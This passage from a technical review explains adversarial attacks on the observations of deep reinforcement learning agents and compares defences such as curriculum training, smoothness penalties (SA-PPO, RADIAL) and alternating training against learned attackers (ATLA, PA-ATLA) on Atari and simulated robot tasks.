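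However, weak attacks cannot explain the collapse in natural return. On Walker2d, this same attack lowered an ordinary agent's return only from 4,620 to 4,589, yet an agent trained under it for half its steps earned −11. Something must have gone wrong in training. Unlike a classifier's mistakes, an agent's mistakes determine which states it visits next, and therefore what it can learn from. The attack also changes with every update of the agent's weights, so the agent is learning in an environment that keeps shifting.

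Errors also compound along a trajectory, a difficulty central to the argument of *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026). A modest change in the attack can therefore turn useful training into hopeless training. If an attack gives the hopper a 0.1% chance of falling at each step, the hopper completes a 1,000-step episode 37% of the time. If the chance is 1%, it completes about one episode in 23,000 and almost never reaches the later part of the task.

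### Raising the budget in stages

These results suggest that the idea was sound but that the attacks had the wrong strength or came at the wrong moments. Kos and Song had already found that the timing of attacks matters greatly. When they attacked only frames with a high estimated value, about 120 per episode, the Pong agent did badly. Attacks on every tenth frame, about 125 per episode, did much less damage. In another early response, Behzadan and Hsu addressed the amount of experience that adversarial training needs. They proposed a procedure called adversarially guided exploration and tested it on a DQN that balances a pole, according to the survey *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

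One remedy for training attacks that are too strong is a curriculum that starts with a small perturbation budget and raises it step by step. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum*, Wu and Vorobeychik (2022) found that this simple curriculum works very poorly. Their method, BCL, makes two additions to it.

The first is repetition. BCL starts with a list of increasing budgets, ε₁ < ε₂ < … < ε_L, and an agent that already withstands a small budget. In each phase, it makes up to K copies of the best agent so far, trains each separately at the current budget, tests them, and passes only the best to the next phase. It can stop before K runs if it has completed a minimum number and one of them has reached a set return.

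A rough calculation shows why selecting after every phase could matter so much. If a single training run succeeds 40% of the time, a simple ten-phase curriculum with one run per phase succeeds about once in 10,000 attempts. With five independent runs per phase, at least one succeeds 92% of the time, and the chance of completing the curriculum rises to about 44%. Mandlekar and colleagues had picked the best of 15 agents only once, at the end of training, whereas BCL selects after every phase. The additional runs require several times as much training.

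The second addition, skipping, lets BCL jump after each phase to the smallest budget that the agent does not yet withstand. This saves time, and in some experiments also produced a more robust agent.

Wu and Vorobeychik also changed what the network learns from a perturbed frame, borrowing from an earlier method called RADIAL. For the action the agent took, training moves the Q-value at the perturbed frame towards the usual target, the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. For every other action, it moves the perturbed frame's Q-value towards the clean frame's.

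In Pong, the resulting agents played almost perfectly at budgets up to 25/255, about a tenth of the full brightness range. The best earlier agent, which used RADIAL with A3C, withstood 5/255, and RADIAL with DQN scored −17.7 at that budget under 30-step PGD. In BankHeist at 15/255, BCL's return under attack was about ten times the best earlier result. Agents can therefore learn from far stronger attacks than those that defeated them in 2020. The improvement cannot be credited to training on attacks alone, however, because the method also pulls Q-values towards their clean values, which makes the network's output smoother.

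### Matching the attack to the state

BCL sets one budget for a whole phase of training. Wu and Vorobeychik considered adjusting the difficulty for each input, as some work on classifiers does, but rejected the idea as not meaningful in reinforcement learning because success depends on a policy's total reward, not its response to one input. Schott and colleagues address this objection by estimating how an attack of a given size in a given state affects the subsequent return.

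A narrow bridge illustrates why the strength of the attack needs to vary with the agent's situation. In open terrain, an agent can lose nearly all its information for a moment and recover. On the bridge, the same attack makes crossing practically impossible, however long the agent trains. If there is another route, a strong attack near the bridge is useful because it teaches the agent to take that route. If there is none, the attack there has to be weak enough for a good policy to get across.

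Their definition compares three values of an action, each for the best policy in its situation: Q_clean without an attack, Q_worst under the worst attack within the budget, and Q_attacked under the attack in question. The attack is α-reward-preserving if

Q_attacked ≥ Q_worst + α · (Q_clean − Q_worst)

With α = 0.6, an action worth 100 without an attack and 20 in the worst case must be worth at least 68 under attack. A safer action, worth 90 without an attack and 60 in the worst case, must be worth at least 78. If the attacks push both actions down to these minimum values, the agent learns to prefer the safer one. More generally, under such attacks it prefers the safer action when the gain in worst-case value exceeds α/(1 − α) times the loss in ordinary value, or 1.5 times the loss for α = 0.6.

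Nobody can compute these best values for a large task, so Schott and colleagues approximate them with a slowly updated copy of the agent. At each step, training proceeds as follows:

1. A gradient attack supplies the direction of the perturbation, and a separate network estimates the return for 40 possible sizes.
2. The algorithm finds the largest size whose estimated return stays above the required minimum.
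3. It draws the actual size at random, mostly below that limit but occasionally above it, so that the network also learns what stronger attacks do.

The estimates must stay current as the agent learns. If they become outdated, the strength of the chosen attacks can drop to zero or jump to its maximum, and the agent may lose the robustness it had gained.

Schott and colleagues tested the method on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, starting from an agent already trained on the task with SAC. Their budget of 0.3 limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, so it is not directly comparable with the per-coordinate budgets above. After 30 million further steps, agents with α between 0.3 and 0.7 did well across the range of attack sizes, and 0.6 was best. Agents trained at one fixed attack size were robust mainly near that size. Training at random sizes gave broader protection, but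 the agent with α = 0.6 earned more reward at every attack size and without an attack. Other gradient attacks gave the same pattern. The experiments covered only one task, with three training runs per setting, so it is too early to say whether the method would help the kinds of agents that failed in 2020.

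## Making the policy's output change little when its input changes little

Smoothness regularisers add to the training objective a penalty that grows with how much the network's output could change within B(s). The agent normally acts on clean observations during training, so this method avoids a problem with adversarial training, which in the 2020 retest often gave the agent experience too poor to learn from.

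This approach assumes that attacks succeed because the network is too sensitive to its input, which training can correct directly. For example, two Pong frames that differ by one brightness level per pixel show the same ball in the same place and call for the same joystick movement, so the network should choose the same action for both. The performance bound for SA-MDPs supports this approach because it limits the loss from an attack to a constant times D, the largest change in the policy's action probabilities within any B(s).

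### A student network that copies the right action

A second network can supply the action labels that an agent otherwise lacks. Fischer, Stalder and colleagues (2019), in *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an ordinary Q-network alongside a student network, which plays the game and learns to copy the Q-network's choices. For each stored state s, PGD finds a perturbed observation ŝ that makes the student less likely to take its preferred action. The student then learns to choose at ŝ the action that the Q-network ranks highest at s. Only the student trains on these perturbed observations, so they cannot directly distort the Q-network's estimates.

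With a budget of 0.004, about one brightness level, four-step PGD cut an ordinary DQN's score from 20.2 to −20.7 in Pong and from 9,407 to 0 in the Atari game Road Runner. The student's score fell only from 16.7 to 15.9 in Pong and from 11,920 to 9,293 in Road Runner. A second version replaced PGD with interval bounds over all of B(s). In each of the five games tested, this student's choices provably withstood changes of more than one brightness level on average, but it scored only 5.1 in Pong without an attack.

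Training a policy to keep the same preferred action when its observation is perturbed works only if the policy chooses from a finite list of actions. For continuous actions, such as a robot's torques, the training penalty must measure how much the perturbation changes the action.

### From total variation to a penalty on the mean action

Zhang and colleagues derived such a penalty from their performance bound and adapted it to PPO, DDPG and DQN. They named the resulting methods SA-PPO, SA-DDPG and SA-DQN, after the state-adversarial MDP.

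The bound uses the total variation distance (TV), which is hard to compute for most distributions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ, is often easier, and it limits the total variation distance from above:

TV ≤ √(KL / 2)

In PPO's Gaussian policy for the robot tasks, the mean μ of each torque depends on the observation, but its standard deviation σ is the same in every state. For two such Gaussians, most terms of the KL divergence cancel, leaving

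KL = ½ Σᵢ (μᵢ(ŝ) − μᵢ(s))² / σᵢ²

where the sum runs over the torques. Suppose there is one torque with σ = 0.5, and a perturbation shifts its mean by 0.1. The KL divergence is ½ × 0.01 / 0.25 = 0.02, so the total variation distance is at most √0.01 = 0.1. (The exact value is about 0.08.) With σ = 1, the same shift would give a limit of only 0.05, because wider distributions overlap more.

SA-PPO takes the largest value of this expression within B(s) for each state the agent has visited, adds these values up and penalises the total:

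penalty = Σₛ max over ŝ in B(s) of ½ Σᵢ (μᵢ(ŝ) − μᵢ(s))² / σᵢ²

The bound depends on the single worst state, but Zhang and colleagues penalise a sum over visited states because a sum is easier to optimise. A small penalty therefore does not guarantee a small loss. A fragile state that the agent rarely visits during training adds little to the sum, and an attacker may be able to steer the agent there.

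### Finding the worst observation in B(s)

To compute the penalty, the training program must find the ŝ that moves the mean action furthest. Plain gradient ascent from the true state s cannot do this because it never leaves s. At ŝ = s the two means are equal, so the squared difference is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. For example, if μ(s) = 3s and σ = 1, the expression to maximise is 4.5(ŝ − s)², and its slope, 9(ŝ − s), is zero at ŝ = s.

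One remedy is to add random noise to each step. Zhang and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which repeats the update

ŝ ← Π[ ŝ + η∇R(ŝ) + √(2η/β) · ξ ]

where R is the expression to maximise, η is the step size, ξ is Gaussian noise and β controls how strong the noise is. The first random push moves ŝ away from s, and from there the gradient can guide it. Ten steps are enough for PPO, and they do not make training ten times slower, since simulating the robot often takes most of the time.

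The other remedy is convex relaxation, which needs no search because it computes an upper bound on R over the whole of B(s). If the true maximum is 0.5, SGLD may underestimate it as 0.3, while the relaxation may overestimate it as 0.9. Reducing the relaxation's upper bound to 0.1 therefore proves that the true maximum is no higher than 0.1. Reducing SGLD's estimate to 0.1 does not, because the search may have missed a worse observation. However, a loose upper bound can penalise changes that no observation in B(s) would cause.

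Shen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy*, avoided the zero gradient by starting the search from a random point near s. For Gaussian policies, their penalty equals SA-PPO's up to a constant factor, but their main aim was to make learning faster. Physical systems usually move smoothly from one state to the next, so similar actions tend to work in similar states, and training that favours smooth policies should need less data. Adding the penalty to TRPO raised the average return on all four simulated bodies they tested, with ten training runs for each.

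The returns of agents trained with the penalty also fell more slowly than those of ordinary agents as perturbations grew. However, the adversarial perturbations maximised the same change in output that the penalty had reduced during training, so the test does not measure how the agents would perform against an attacker who tries to lower their return directly.

Looking for smooth policies has some theoretical support. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023) proves that if rewards and transitions vary smoothly with the state, a smooth policy can come as close to the optimal return as desired. The policy may have to vary more steeply to come closer, and halving the permitted shortfall doubles the guarantee's bound on steepness.

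### Penalties for DDPG and DQN

DDPG's policy is deterministic, so the total variation distance is 1 whenever two actions differ, however slightly, and provides no useful gradient for training. Zhang and colleagues therefore imagine adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each action. If the original actions are a small Euclidean distance d apart, the total variation distance between the noisy ones is approximately d / (σ√(2π)). (The published constant is twice as large because the proof omits the factor of ½ in the definition of total variation, but the penalty's weight can be adjusted to compensate.) SA-DDPG accordingly penalises the largest distance between the action at s and the action at any ŝ in B(s). The noise is needed only for the derivation, so training can omit it.

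For DQN, the total variation distance can only be 0 or 1, which again gives no gradient. SA-DQN instead looks at how close a rival action comes to overtaking the preferred one. If a* is the action the network prefers at s, the penalty for that state is

max( max over ŝ and a ≠ a* of [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*)], −c )

where c is a positive margin. A rival that leads by 0.3 at some ŝ gives a penalty of 0.3. The penalty keeps falling until a* leads every rival by at least c throughout B(s), and further gains earn nothing. The gap between two Q-values is generally not at a minimum at s, so ordinary PGD can search for the worst ŝ. Convex relaxation works here too.

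The penalty treats the action the network currently rates highest as the correct one, and early in training that action is often wrong. Zhang and colleagues leave the penalty out for the first quarter of DQN training, then gradually raise the perturbation budget from zero. A training run took about 15 hours for an ordinary DQN, 40 when the penalty was computed by gradient search, and 50 when it was computed by convex relaxation.

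### RADIAL penalises only the changes that matter

SA-DQN treats all rival actions alike, but switching to an action that is almost as good does little harm. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, introduced RADIAL, which weights each possible switch by what it would cost. Interval arithmetic first gives a lower and an upper bound on every action's Q-value over B(s). If a is the action the agent took, the penalty for each other action y is

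Q_diff · max(0, upper bound of Q(y) − lower bound of Q(a) + ½ Q_diff)

where Q_diff is the amount by which Q(s, a) exceeds Q(s, y), or zero if it does not. The second factor measures how far the two intervals overlap, plus a safety margin of half the gap.

Suppose "up" has a Q-value of 3 and "down" a Q-value of 1, and an attacker could move each by up to 1.2 in either direction. The interval is then [1.8, 4.2] for "up" and [−0.2, 2.2] for "down". The intervals overlap by 0.4, the difference between the Q-values (Q_diff) is 2, and the margin is 1, so the penalty is 2 × (0.4 + 1) = 2.8. If training narrows the intervals to [2.5, 3.5] and [0.5, 1.5], the penalty drops to zero. If "down" is instead worth 2.9 and the intervals keep their original widths, the overlap grows to 2.3. But Q_diff is then only 0.1 and the margin 0.05, so the penalty is 0.1 × (2.3 + 0.05) = 0.235, about a twelfth of the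 first one.

The margin also affects the accuracy of the Q-values. According to Oikarinen and colleagues, SA-DQN uses a fixed margin of 1. When two actions are really worth 3 and 2.9, the network can only satisfy that margin by exaggerating the difference between them. On an episode of Freeway, SA-DQN consistently overestimated its Q-values.

RADIAL's margin scales with the gap, but the fraction still has to be chosen carefully. In Road Runner, a margin of half the gap gave a score of 44,495 without an attack, while a quarter gave 20,385 and three quarters gave 4,870. The agent trained with three quarters also scored exactly 4,870 under every attack, a sign that it had collapsed into a simple policy that hardly used the image.

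Torques are continuous, so there is no list of alternative actions to compare. RADIAL instead changes PPO's probability ratio and keeps the clipping formula the same. When an action has a positive advantage, RADIAL replaces the new policy's probability of that action with the lowest probability that any observation in B(s) could produce, and when the advantage is negative, it uses the highest.

If an action's probability was 0.2 under the old policy and is 0.24 under the new one, the ordinary ratio is 1.2. If an attacker could move the new probability anywhere between 0.15 and 0.3, RADIAL instead uses 0.15 / 0.2 = 0.75 when the action turned out well and 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5 when it turned out badly. Training therefore makes good actions likely and bad ones unlikely even under the worst perturbation. RADIAL combines this worst-case objective with the ordinary one, giving them equal weight in the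 PPO experiments. SA-PPO, unlike RADIAL, penalises a shift in the mean action whether the shift would help or hurt.

### Results in the original papers

The table shows the natural return, then the attacked return, for agents trained by Zhang and colleagues. For PPO and DDPG, the attacked return is the lowest under five attacks; for DQN, it is the return under ten-step PGD.

| Task | Budget | Ordinary agent | Penalty, gradient search | Penalty, convex relaxation |
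|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (PPO) | 0.075 | 3,168 / 734 | 3,523 / 1,403 | 3,704 / 1,224 |
| Walker2d (PPO) | 0.05 | 4,620 / 914 | 4,912 / 2,468 | 4,487 / 2,076 |
| Humanoid (PPO) | 0.075 | 5,271 / 884 | 6,624 / 6,074 | 6,401 / 4,690 |
| Ant (DDPG) | 0.2 | 1,487 / 142 | 2,186 / 2,007 | 2,254 / 1,820 |
| Pong (DQN) | 1/255 | 21 / −21 | 21 / 21 | 21 / 21 |
| Freeway (DQN) | 1/255 | 34 / 0 | 33.9 / 23.7 | 30 / 30 |
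| BankHeist (DQN) | 1/255 | 1,308 / 56 | 1,245 / 1,006 | 1,235 / 1,232 |

The penalty raised the return under attack on every task, including the three PPO tasks on which adversarial training had collapsed. Each PPO entry describes a single agent, and each DDPG entry describes the median agent of 11. Zhang and colleagues also trained at least 15 PPO agents of each kind, and the median and quartiles of their return under attack improved too. Under attack, convex relaxation did better than the gradient search in Freeway and BankHeist but worse on the three PPO tasks.

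Oikarinen and colleagues took Zhang and colleagues' ordinary DQN agents and trained them further with RADIAL at a perturbation budget of 1/255. They tested both methods against ten-step PGD attacks at up to five times that budget.

| Game | SA-DQN, natural | SA-DQN, 5/255 | RADIAL, natural | RADIAL, 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | −19.8 | 21 | 21 |
| Freeway | 30 | 27.7 | 33.2 | 29.1 |
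| BankHeist | 1,238 | 1,130 | 1,350 | 1,183 |
| Road Runner | 45,870 | 3,350 | 44,495 | 23,820 |

RADIAL scored higher at the larger budget in all four games, although Wu and Vorobeychik's longer attack later defeated this kind of agent in Pong. RADIAL also trained in 17 hours, compared with 35 for SA-DQN on the same hardware, because it needs only interval arithmetic. SA-DQN was unreliable with interval bounds alone. It still played Pong perfectly at a budget of 1/255, but it scored 0 in BankHeist even without an attack.

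Since Atari agents play the same game in training and testing, Oikarinen and colleagues also used ProcGen, a set of games with automatically generated levels. They trained PPO agents on 200 levels and tested them on the full range. Under perturbations of up to 5/255, the ordinary agent's score in FruitBot fell from 26.1 to 8.5, while RADIAL's fell from 26.1 to 25.8. In CoinRun, the ordinary agent's score fell from 6.7 to 3.4 and RADIAL's stayed at 6.7. The robustness therefore carried over to unfamiliar levels. In a third game, Jumper, RADIAL kept most of its score under attack but scored lower than the ordinary agent without an attack, at 3.9 against 4.2.

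Some networks withstand attacks even when trained without a penalty. In Pong, an undefended A3C agent won every point under attacks with a budget of 3/255, while the ordinary DQN lost every point. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that the A3C network's max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small patch, suppress many small changes. They also think that A3C's more random training prepares the agent for occasional wrong actions. The first explanation fits the view that the vulnerability comes from the network, but the second concerns how well the policy recovers from mistakes.

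### When a small change in action is enough

A smoothness regulariser limits how much an action changes, but the harm a change does depends on the situation. Imagine a robot walking 5 cm from the edge of a cliff, and an attacker who can shift its observed position by 10 cm. A perfectly smooth controller would make a small correction of about 10 cm and walk off the cliff. Making the controller less sensitive would also weaken its response to real drift. Walking further from the edge would be safer, but the smoothness penalty doesn't reward that.

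Two attacks tested by Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difference between how much a policy's output changes and how much harm the change does. The maximal action difference attack looks for the observation that changes the output most, and the SA-PPO penalty limits that change. The Robust Sarsa attack learns Q-values for the trained policy by observing it act, then uses them to look for the observation that leads to the worst action for the true state. The SA-PPO hopper trained with SGLD earned 3,523 without an attack, 2,997 under the first attack and 1,403 under the second, though both attacks had the same budget. The second attack probably changed the hopper's torques no more than the first, but in a more harmful direction.

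On simulated robots, at a budget of 0.075, the RADIAL hopper scored 3,252 and the walker 4,475, compared with 3,165 and 3,264 for SA-PPO. But the comparison used only the maximal action difference attack, so it doesn't show how RADIAL would do against the attack that lowered the SA-PPO hopper's score most.

Zhang and colleagues (2021) distinguish two sources of fragility, errors in the network and an intrinsic weakness of the policy, and point out that smoothing the network does not explicitly address the second. Smoothing the policy itself would not have helped in their grid world either. A policy completely insensitive to false reports that the agent is in a neighbouring cell would need the same action probabilities in any two neighbouring cells, and therefore in the whole grid, so it would ignore the agent's position.

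Atari games rarely pose this dilemma at small budgets. When the ball in Pong moves by a pixel, some brightness values change by far more than one level, so B(s) at 1/255 hardly ever contains a different real frame. A network can therefore ignore every permitted perturbation and still distinguish real situations. Zhang and colleagues also think the main weakness of Atari agents probably lies in the network. The hopper, by contrast, observes continuous heights, angles and velocities, so B(s) includes other postures it could really be in, and some of these may need different torques.

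Smoothness may still be useful when an agent trains against a strong attacker. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) combines the two and reports that the regulariser made relatively little difference for the hopper and the walker, where the perturbations were small, but was essential for Ant, a four-legged body whose observations contain 111 numbers. One proposed explanation is that the agent cannot counter the attacker on Ant without some smoothing. Another is that the attacker learns from value estimates that pass through the agent's policy, and cannot learn well if that policy changes too abruptly.

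## Training against a learned attacker

A smoothness penalty corrects errors in the network, but it does not address policy weakness, the other source of fragility that Zhang and colleagues identified in 2021. A policy has this weakness if its way of acting succeeds only when the observations are accurate.

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, give the example of an agent with two routes home, both safe when nobody attacks. One passes close to a bomb, where even a slight change of action is fatal, as in the cliff example. Ordinary training gives the agent no reason to take the other route. To learn how much reward it would lose on each route under attack, the agent must train against an attacker strong enough to reveal the difference.

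The grid world with traps shows such a weakness, since the agent there uses a table of moves and no network. Suppose the agent is just to the left of a trap, and the attacker makes it observe the cell above its own, where the best move is to the right. The agent then steps into the trap, and the attacker can do this again from wherever the agent goes next. With a discount factor of 0.9, entering a trap every second step gives a total penalty of 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …, or about 5.3, while the reward for reaching the target is at most 1.

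The controller that escaped this attacker has eight internal states. Each observation moves it from one state to another, so its response to a reported cell depends on what it observed before.

### How the attacker learns

Since the attacker faces an ordinary MDP when the agent's policy is fixed, Zhang and colleagues could train it with PPO. Later papers call the resulting attack SA-RL. At each step:

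1. The attacker's network receives the true state s and proposes a perturbation Δ, with one number for each coordinate of the observation.
2. The program projects s + Δ onto B(s). Under the l-infinity norm, this means clipping each coordinate. With the hopper's budget of 0.075, a proposed shift of 0.2 becomes 0.075, and a shift of −0.03 stays as it is.
3. The agent acts on the resulting observation ŝ, and the environment returns a reward r and the next state s′.
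4. The attacker stores (s, Δ, −r, s′). Its reward is the agent's with the sign reversed, so PPO makes the perturbations that cost the agent most over the rest of the episode more probable.

This requires observing the true state and running the agent for many episodes, though not access to the agent's weights.

With a perturbation budget of 0.15, Robust Sarsa, the strongest earlier attack, reduced the returns of undefended PPO agents to 489 on HalfCheetah and 268 on Ant. The learned attacker reduced them to −660 and −872. Robust Sarsa made the robots stop, while the learned attacker made them run backwards. To find attacks this strong, Zhang and colleagues trained 100 to 200 attackers with different settings against each agent and reported the most damaging one.

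### Training the agent and the attacker in turn

Zhang and colleagues then trained agents against learned attackers. In their method, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), the agent and the attacker both start untrained. In each round, the attacker first stays fixed while the agent collects a batch of experience on perturbed observations and PPO updates the agent's policy once. Then the agent stays fixed while the attacker collects its own batch and PPO updates the attacker once. The rounds continue for millions of steps.

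The agent has to learn from the perturbed observation ŝ, even though the training program also knows the true state s. Agents trained on s did worse. The agent chooses its action in response to ŝ, so crediting that action to s would reinforce a response to an observation the agent never received.

Both networks start untrained, so the attacker is weak at first and improves along with the agent, which resembles a curriculum. This may not be enough for the agent to converge. When Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) reimplemented ATLA in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, they raised the budget gradually while the agent trained but used the full budget while the attacker trained. They consider this schedule, which the original code lacked, important for convergence.

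### Why a recurrent policy helps

Against a fixed attacker, the agent faces a partially observable problem, in which memory is often useful. Exact solvers for such problems cope only with small environments, so Zhang and colleagues gave the agent a long short-term memory (LSTM) network. This is a recurrent network, which carries an internal summary of the past from one step to the next. PPO then compares the new and old probabilities of an action given the whole history:

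ρ = π_new(a | h) / π_old(a | h), with h = (ŝ₀, a₀, ŝ₁, a₁, …, ŝₜ)

Past observations can help an agent judge a joint's speed under attack. An attacker can falsify every speed reading, but each reported angle must stay within the budget of the true one. If that budget is 0.05 radians, the reported change in angle over any period is wrong by at most 0.1 radians. The average speed calculated from that change can be off by up to 1 radian per second over a tenth of a second, but by only 0.1 radians per second over a full second. An agent with memory can use these limits to check the speed readings, which an agent that sees only the current observation can't do.

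Memory is of little use unless the agent also trains under attack. In ordinary training every observation is correct, so the agent gets no reward for checking one observation against another.

### What each part contributed

Zhang and colleagues tested these parts separately and together. The table gives the natural return, then the lowest return under six kinds of attack, including the learned attacker. The attack budgets were 0.075 for Hopper, 0.05 for Walker2d and 0.15 for the other two environments. "Critic attack" is the older form of adversarial training, which uses a gradient attack to lower the agent's value estimates. "Penalty" is the smoothness regulariser from SA-PPO.

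| Agent | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, feedforward | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 7,117 / −660 | 5,687 / −872 |
| PPO, recurrent | 3,060 / 784 | 2,785 / 1,259 | 5,609 / −886 | 5,696 / −513 |
| Critic attack, feedforward | 2,755 / 291 | 4,058 / 733 | 5,241 / 447 | 3,469 / −672 |
| Penalty, feedforward | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 4,292 / 2,511 |
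| ATLA, feedforward | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 5,417 / 2,170 | 4,894 / 33 |
| ATLA, recurrent | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 5,612 / 716 |
| ATLA, recurrent, with penalty | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 6,157 / 4,806 | 5,359 / 3,765 |

Each entry describes one agent. Results vary so much between training runs that Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents per setting, ranked them under four of the weaker attacks and reported the median agent.

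A stronger training attack clearly helped. With a feedforward network, which has no memory, ATLA beat training on the critic attack on all four robots. Training on the critic attack did not ruin the agents' returns without an attack, as it had in the 2020 retest, but it still left them less robust than ordinary PPO on two robots. Adding memory changed little on its own, but combined with ATLA it raised the return under attack on every robot.

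The Ant results favour the view that the network itself is fragile. The attacked return was −872 for ordinary PPO, 33 for ATLA with a feedforward network, 716 with a recurrent one and 3,765 once the smoothness penalty was added. The penalty without any attacker reached 2,511, so on this robot it helped far more than training against an attacker did. But Ant's observations contain 111 numbers, and an attacker that must learn to perturb all of them may have been too weak to provide useful training, so the ablation cannot establish whether the low returns without the penalty came from a fragile network or a poor attacker.

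On Walker2d, by contrast, adding the penalty to recurrent ATLA raised the attacked return only from 3,219 to 3,239. The best evidence for the policy view comes from Hopper, where a smoother network could not make up for a policy that had never been trained on false observations. Zhang and colleagues increased the penalty's weight step by step, but the hopper never became as robust as their ATLA agents, and at the largest weight its natural return fell to 1,436.

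The case for the attacker alone is weaker than the paper suggests. It states that feedforward ATLA outperforms the penalty on Hopper and Walker2d, but its results show the penalty ahead on all four robots. The paper also reports no results for a recurrent agent with the penalty and no attacker, so readers cannot tell how much of the rise from 2,511 to 3,765 on Ant came from the attacker and how much from memory. The two agents with these scores also used different versions of the penalty. The recurrent one used a two-step gradient search because convex relaxation requires a lot of computation for an LSTM.

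### Choosing the wrong action first

SA-RL's difficulty with large observations becomes severe in Atari games, where the attacker would have to choose 28,224 numbers at every step. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, observed that a perturbation affects the agent only through the action it causes, and an Atari game has at most 18 actions. Their attack, PA-AD (Policy Adversarial Actor Director), therefore splits the work in two:

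- The director is a network trained by reinforcement learning. It receives the true state and chooses how the agent's behaviour should change.
- The actor is a gradient search that needs no training. It looks within B(s) for the observation that changes the agent's behaviour most in the chosen direction.

Suppose a Pong agent chooses its actions at random, with probabilities of 0.7 for up, 0.2 for staying still and 0.1 for down. The director proposes the direction (−1, 0, 1), which shifts probability from up to down. The actor then searches for the frame that shifts the most probability this way, and perhaps finds one that gives 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The agent draws its action from these new probabilities, and the director receives the negative of the agent's reward. For a DQN, which does not choose at random, the director picks an action, and the actor tries to make that action score highest.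 For a robot, the director picks a set of torques, and the actor brings the agent's output as close to them as it can.

The actor can always push as far as the budget allows, so the director only has to plan the direction. If later behaviour stays fixed, the agent's expected return from a state is Σₐ p(a) Q(s, a), where p(a) is the probability of action a under attack. This sum changes at a constant rate along any direction, so if a small push lowers the return, a larger push in the same direction lowers it more. Sun and colleagues prove that the best director, paired with an exact actor, is an optimal attacker. In practice the actor's gradient search is approximate, so the proof does not guarantee that PA-AD finds the worst case.

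In Pong, with a budget of 0.0002, about a twentieth of a brightness level, PA-AD cut an undefended DQN's return from 21 to −21. SA-RL, trained for the same number of steps, lowered it only to 20. In Road Runner, with a budget of 0.0005, the return fell from 46,278 to 0 under PA-AD and to 43,615 under SA-RL.

The advantage is smaller on robots, whose observations contain far fewer numbers. PA-AD reduced the undefended Hopper agent's score to 160, compared with 636 under SA-RL, and Ant's to −2,580, compared with −872. On HalfCheetah, SA-RL did more damage, reducing the score to −660, compared with −356 under PA-AD. PA-AD also needs the agent's weights, because the actor follows gradients through the agent's network. Someone training an agent always has these weights, though a real attacker may not.

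PA-ATLA uses ATLA's alternating loop with PA-AD as the attacker. Sun and colleagues compared it with the recurrent ATLA agents that also had the penalty. On Ant, PA-ATLA's lowest return under five attacks was 2,986. The ATLA agent that had kept a return of 3,765 fell to 220 under PA-AD. PA-ATLA's lowest return was also higher than ATLA's on the other three robots. They also report that PA-ATLA improved Atari agents at budgets up to 3/255.

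### Two later comparisons

Two later papers compared training against learned attackers with the smoothness penalty under wider sets of attacks. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) used recurrent networks where the published code offered them, and combined ATLA and PA-ATLA with the penalty in every case except ATLA on Walker2d. Andam and colleagues (2026) trained policies with each method alone, using the same feedforward network and two million steps. The table gives the lowest return under any attack.

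| Comparison | Robot | Penalty alone | ATLA | PA-ATLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Hopper | 1,528 | 1,806 | 1,020 |
| 2025 | Walker2d | 281 | 2,359 | 1,625 |
| 2025 | HalfCheetah | 2,839 | 3,504 | 3,235 |
| 2025 | Ant | 3,196 | 2,408 | 2,700 |
| 2026 | Hopper | 1,129 | 869 | 615 |
| 2026 | Walker2d | 401 | 222 | 1,624 |
| 2026 | HalfCheetah | 3,796 | 343 | 1,934 |

The learned attackers did best in the 2025 comparison, where they were mostly combined with the smoothing penalty and trained for twice as many steps. Without the penalty, in 2026, they did worse than the penalty alone on Hopper and HalfCheetah. Two million steps may have been too few for them, since Zhang and colleagues had trained ATLA for five million on these robots. Walker2d's returns had standard deviations of up to about 2,000 across episodes, so the gap between 401 and 222 is not meaningful. PA-ATLA's lead over ATLA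 disappeared on three of the four robots in 2025. The results support adding a learned attacker to smoothing but give little reason to replace smoothing with one.

### The cost of a second learner

Each attacker update needs new episodes with the current agent, because PPO cannot use data from an agent that has since changed. In the 2025 comparison, ATLA and PA-ATLA took 10 million steps on three robots and 20 million on Ant, twice as many as PPO with the penalty took. Training on a real robot would therefore require twice as much operating time.

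On HalfCheetah, Andam and colleagues found that ATLA took 2.1 times as long as ordinary PPO, and PA-ATLA took 3.9 times as long. The smoothing penalty alone took 1.9 times as long, so in a fast simulator ATLA needs little more computing time than smoothing. PA-ATLA spent over half its time collecting experience, probably because the actor has to run its gradient search at every step.

### Why alternating training may not settle

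ATLA is meant to reach a Nash equilibrium, but improving the agent and the attacker in turn does not guarantee one. In the lamp example, if each always adopts its best response to the other, the agent alternates between pressing the observed side and pressing the opposite one, while the attacker alternates between swapping the sides and reporting them correctly. The agent never reaches the coin-flipping policy that would protect it. Small updates do not remove the problem, because the agent's policy can oscillate around the coin-flipping one without converging to it.

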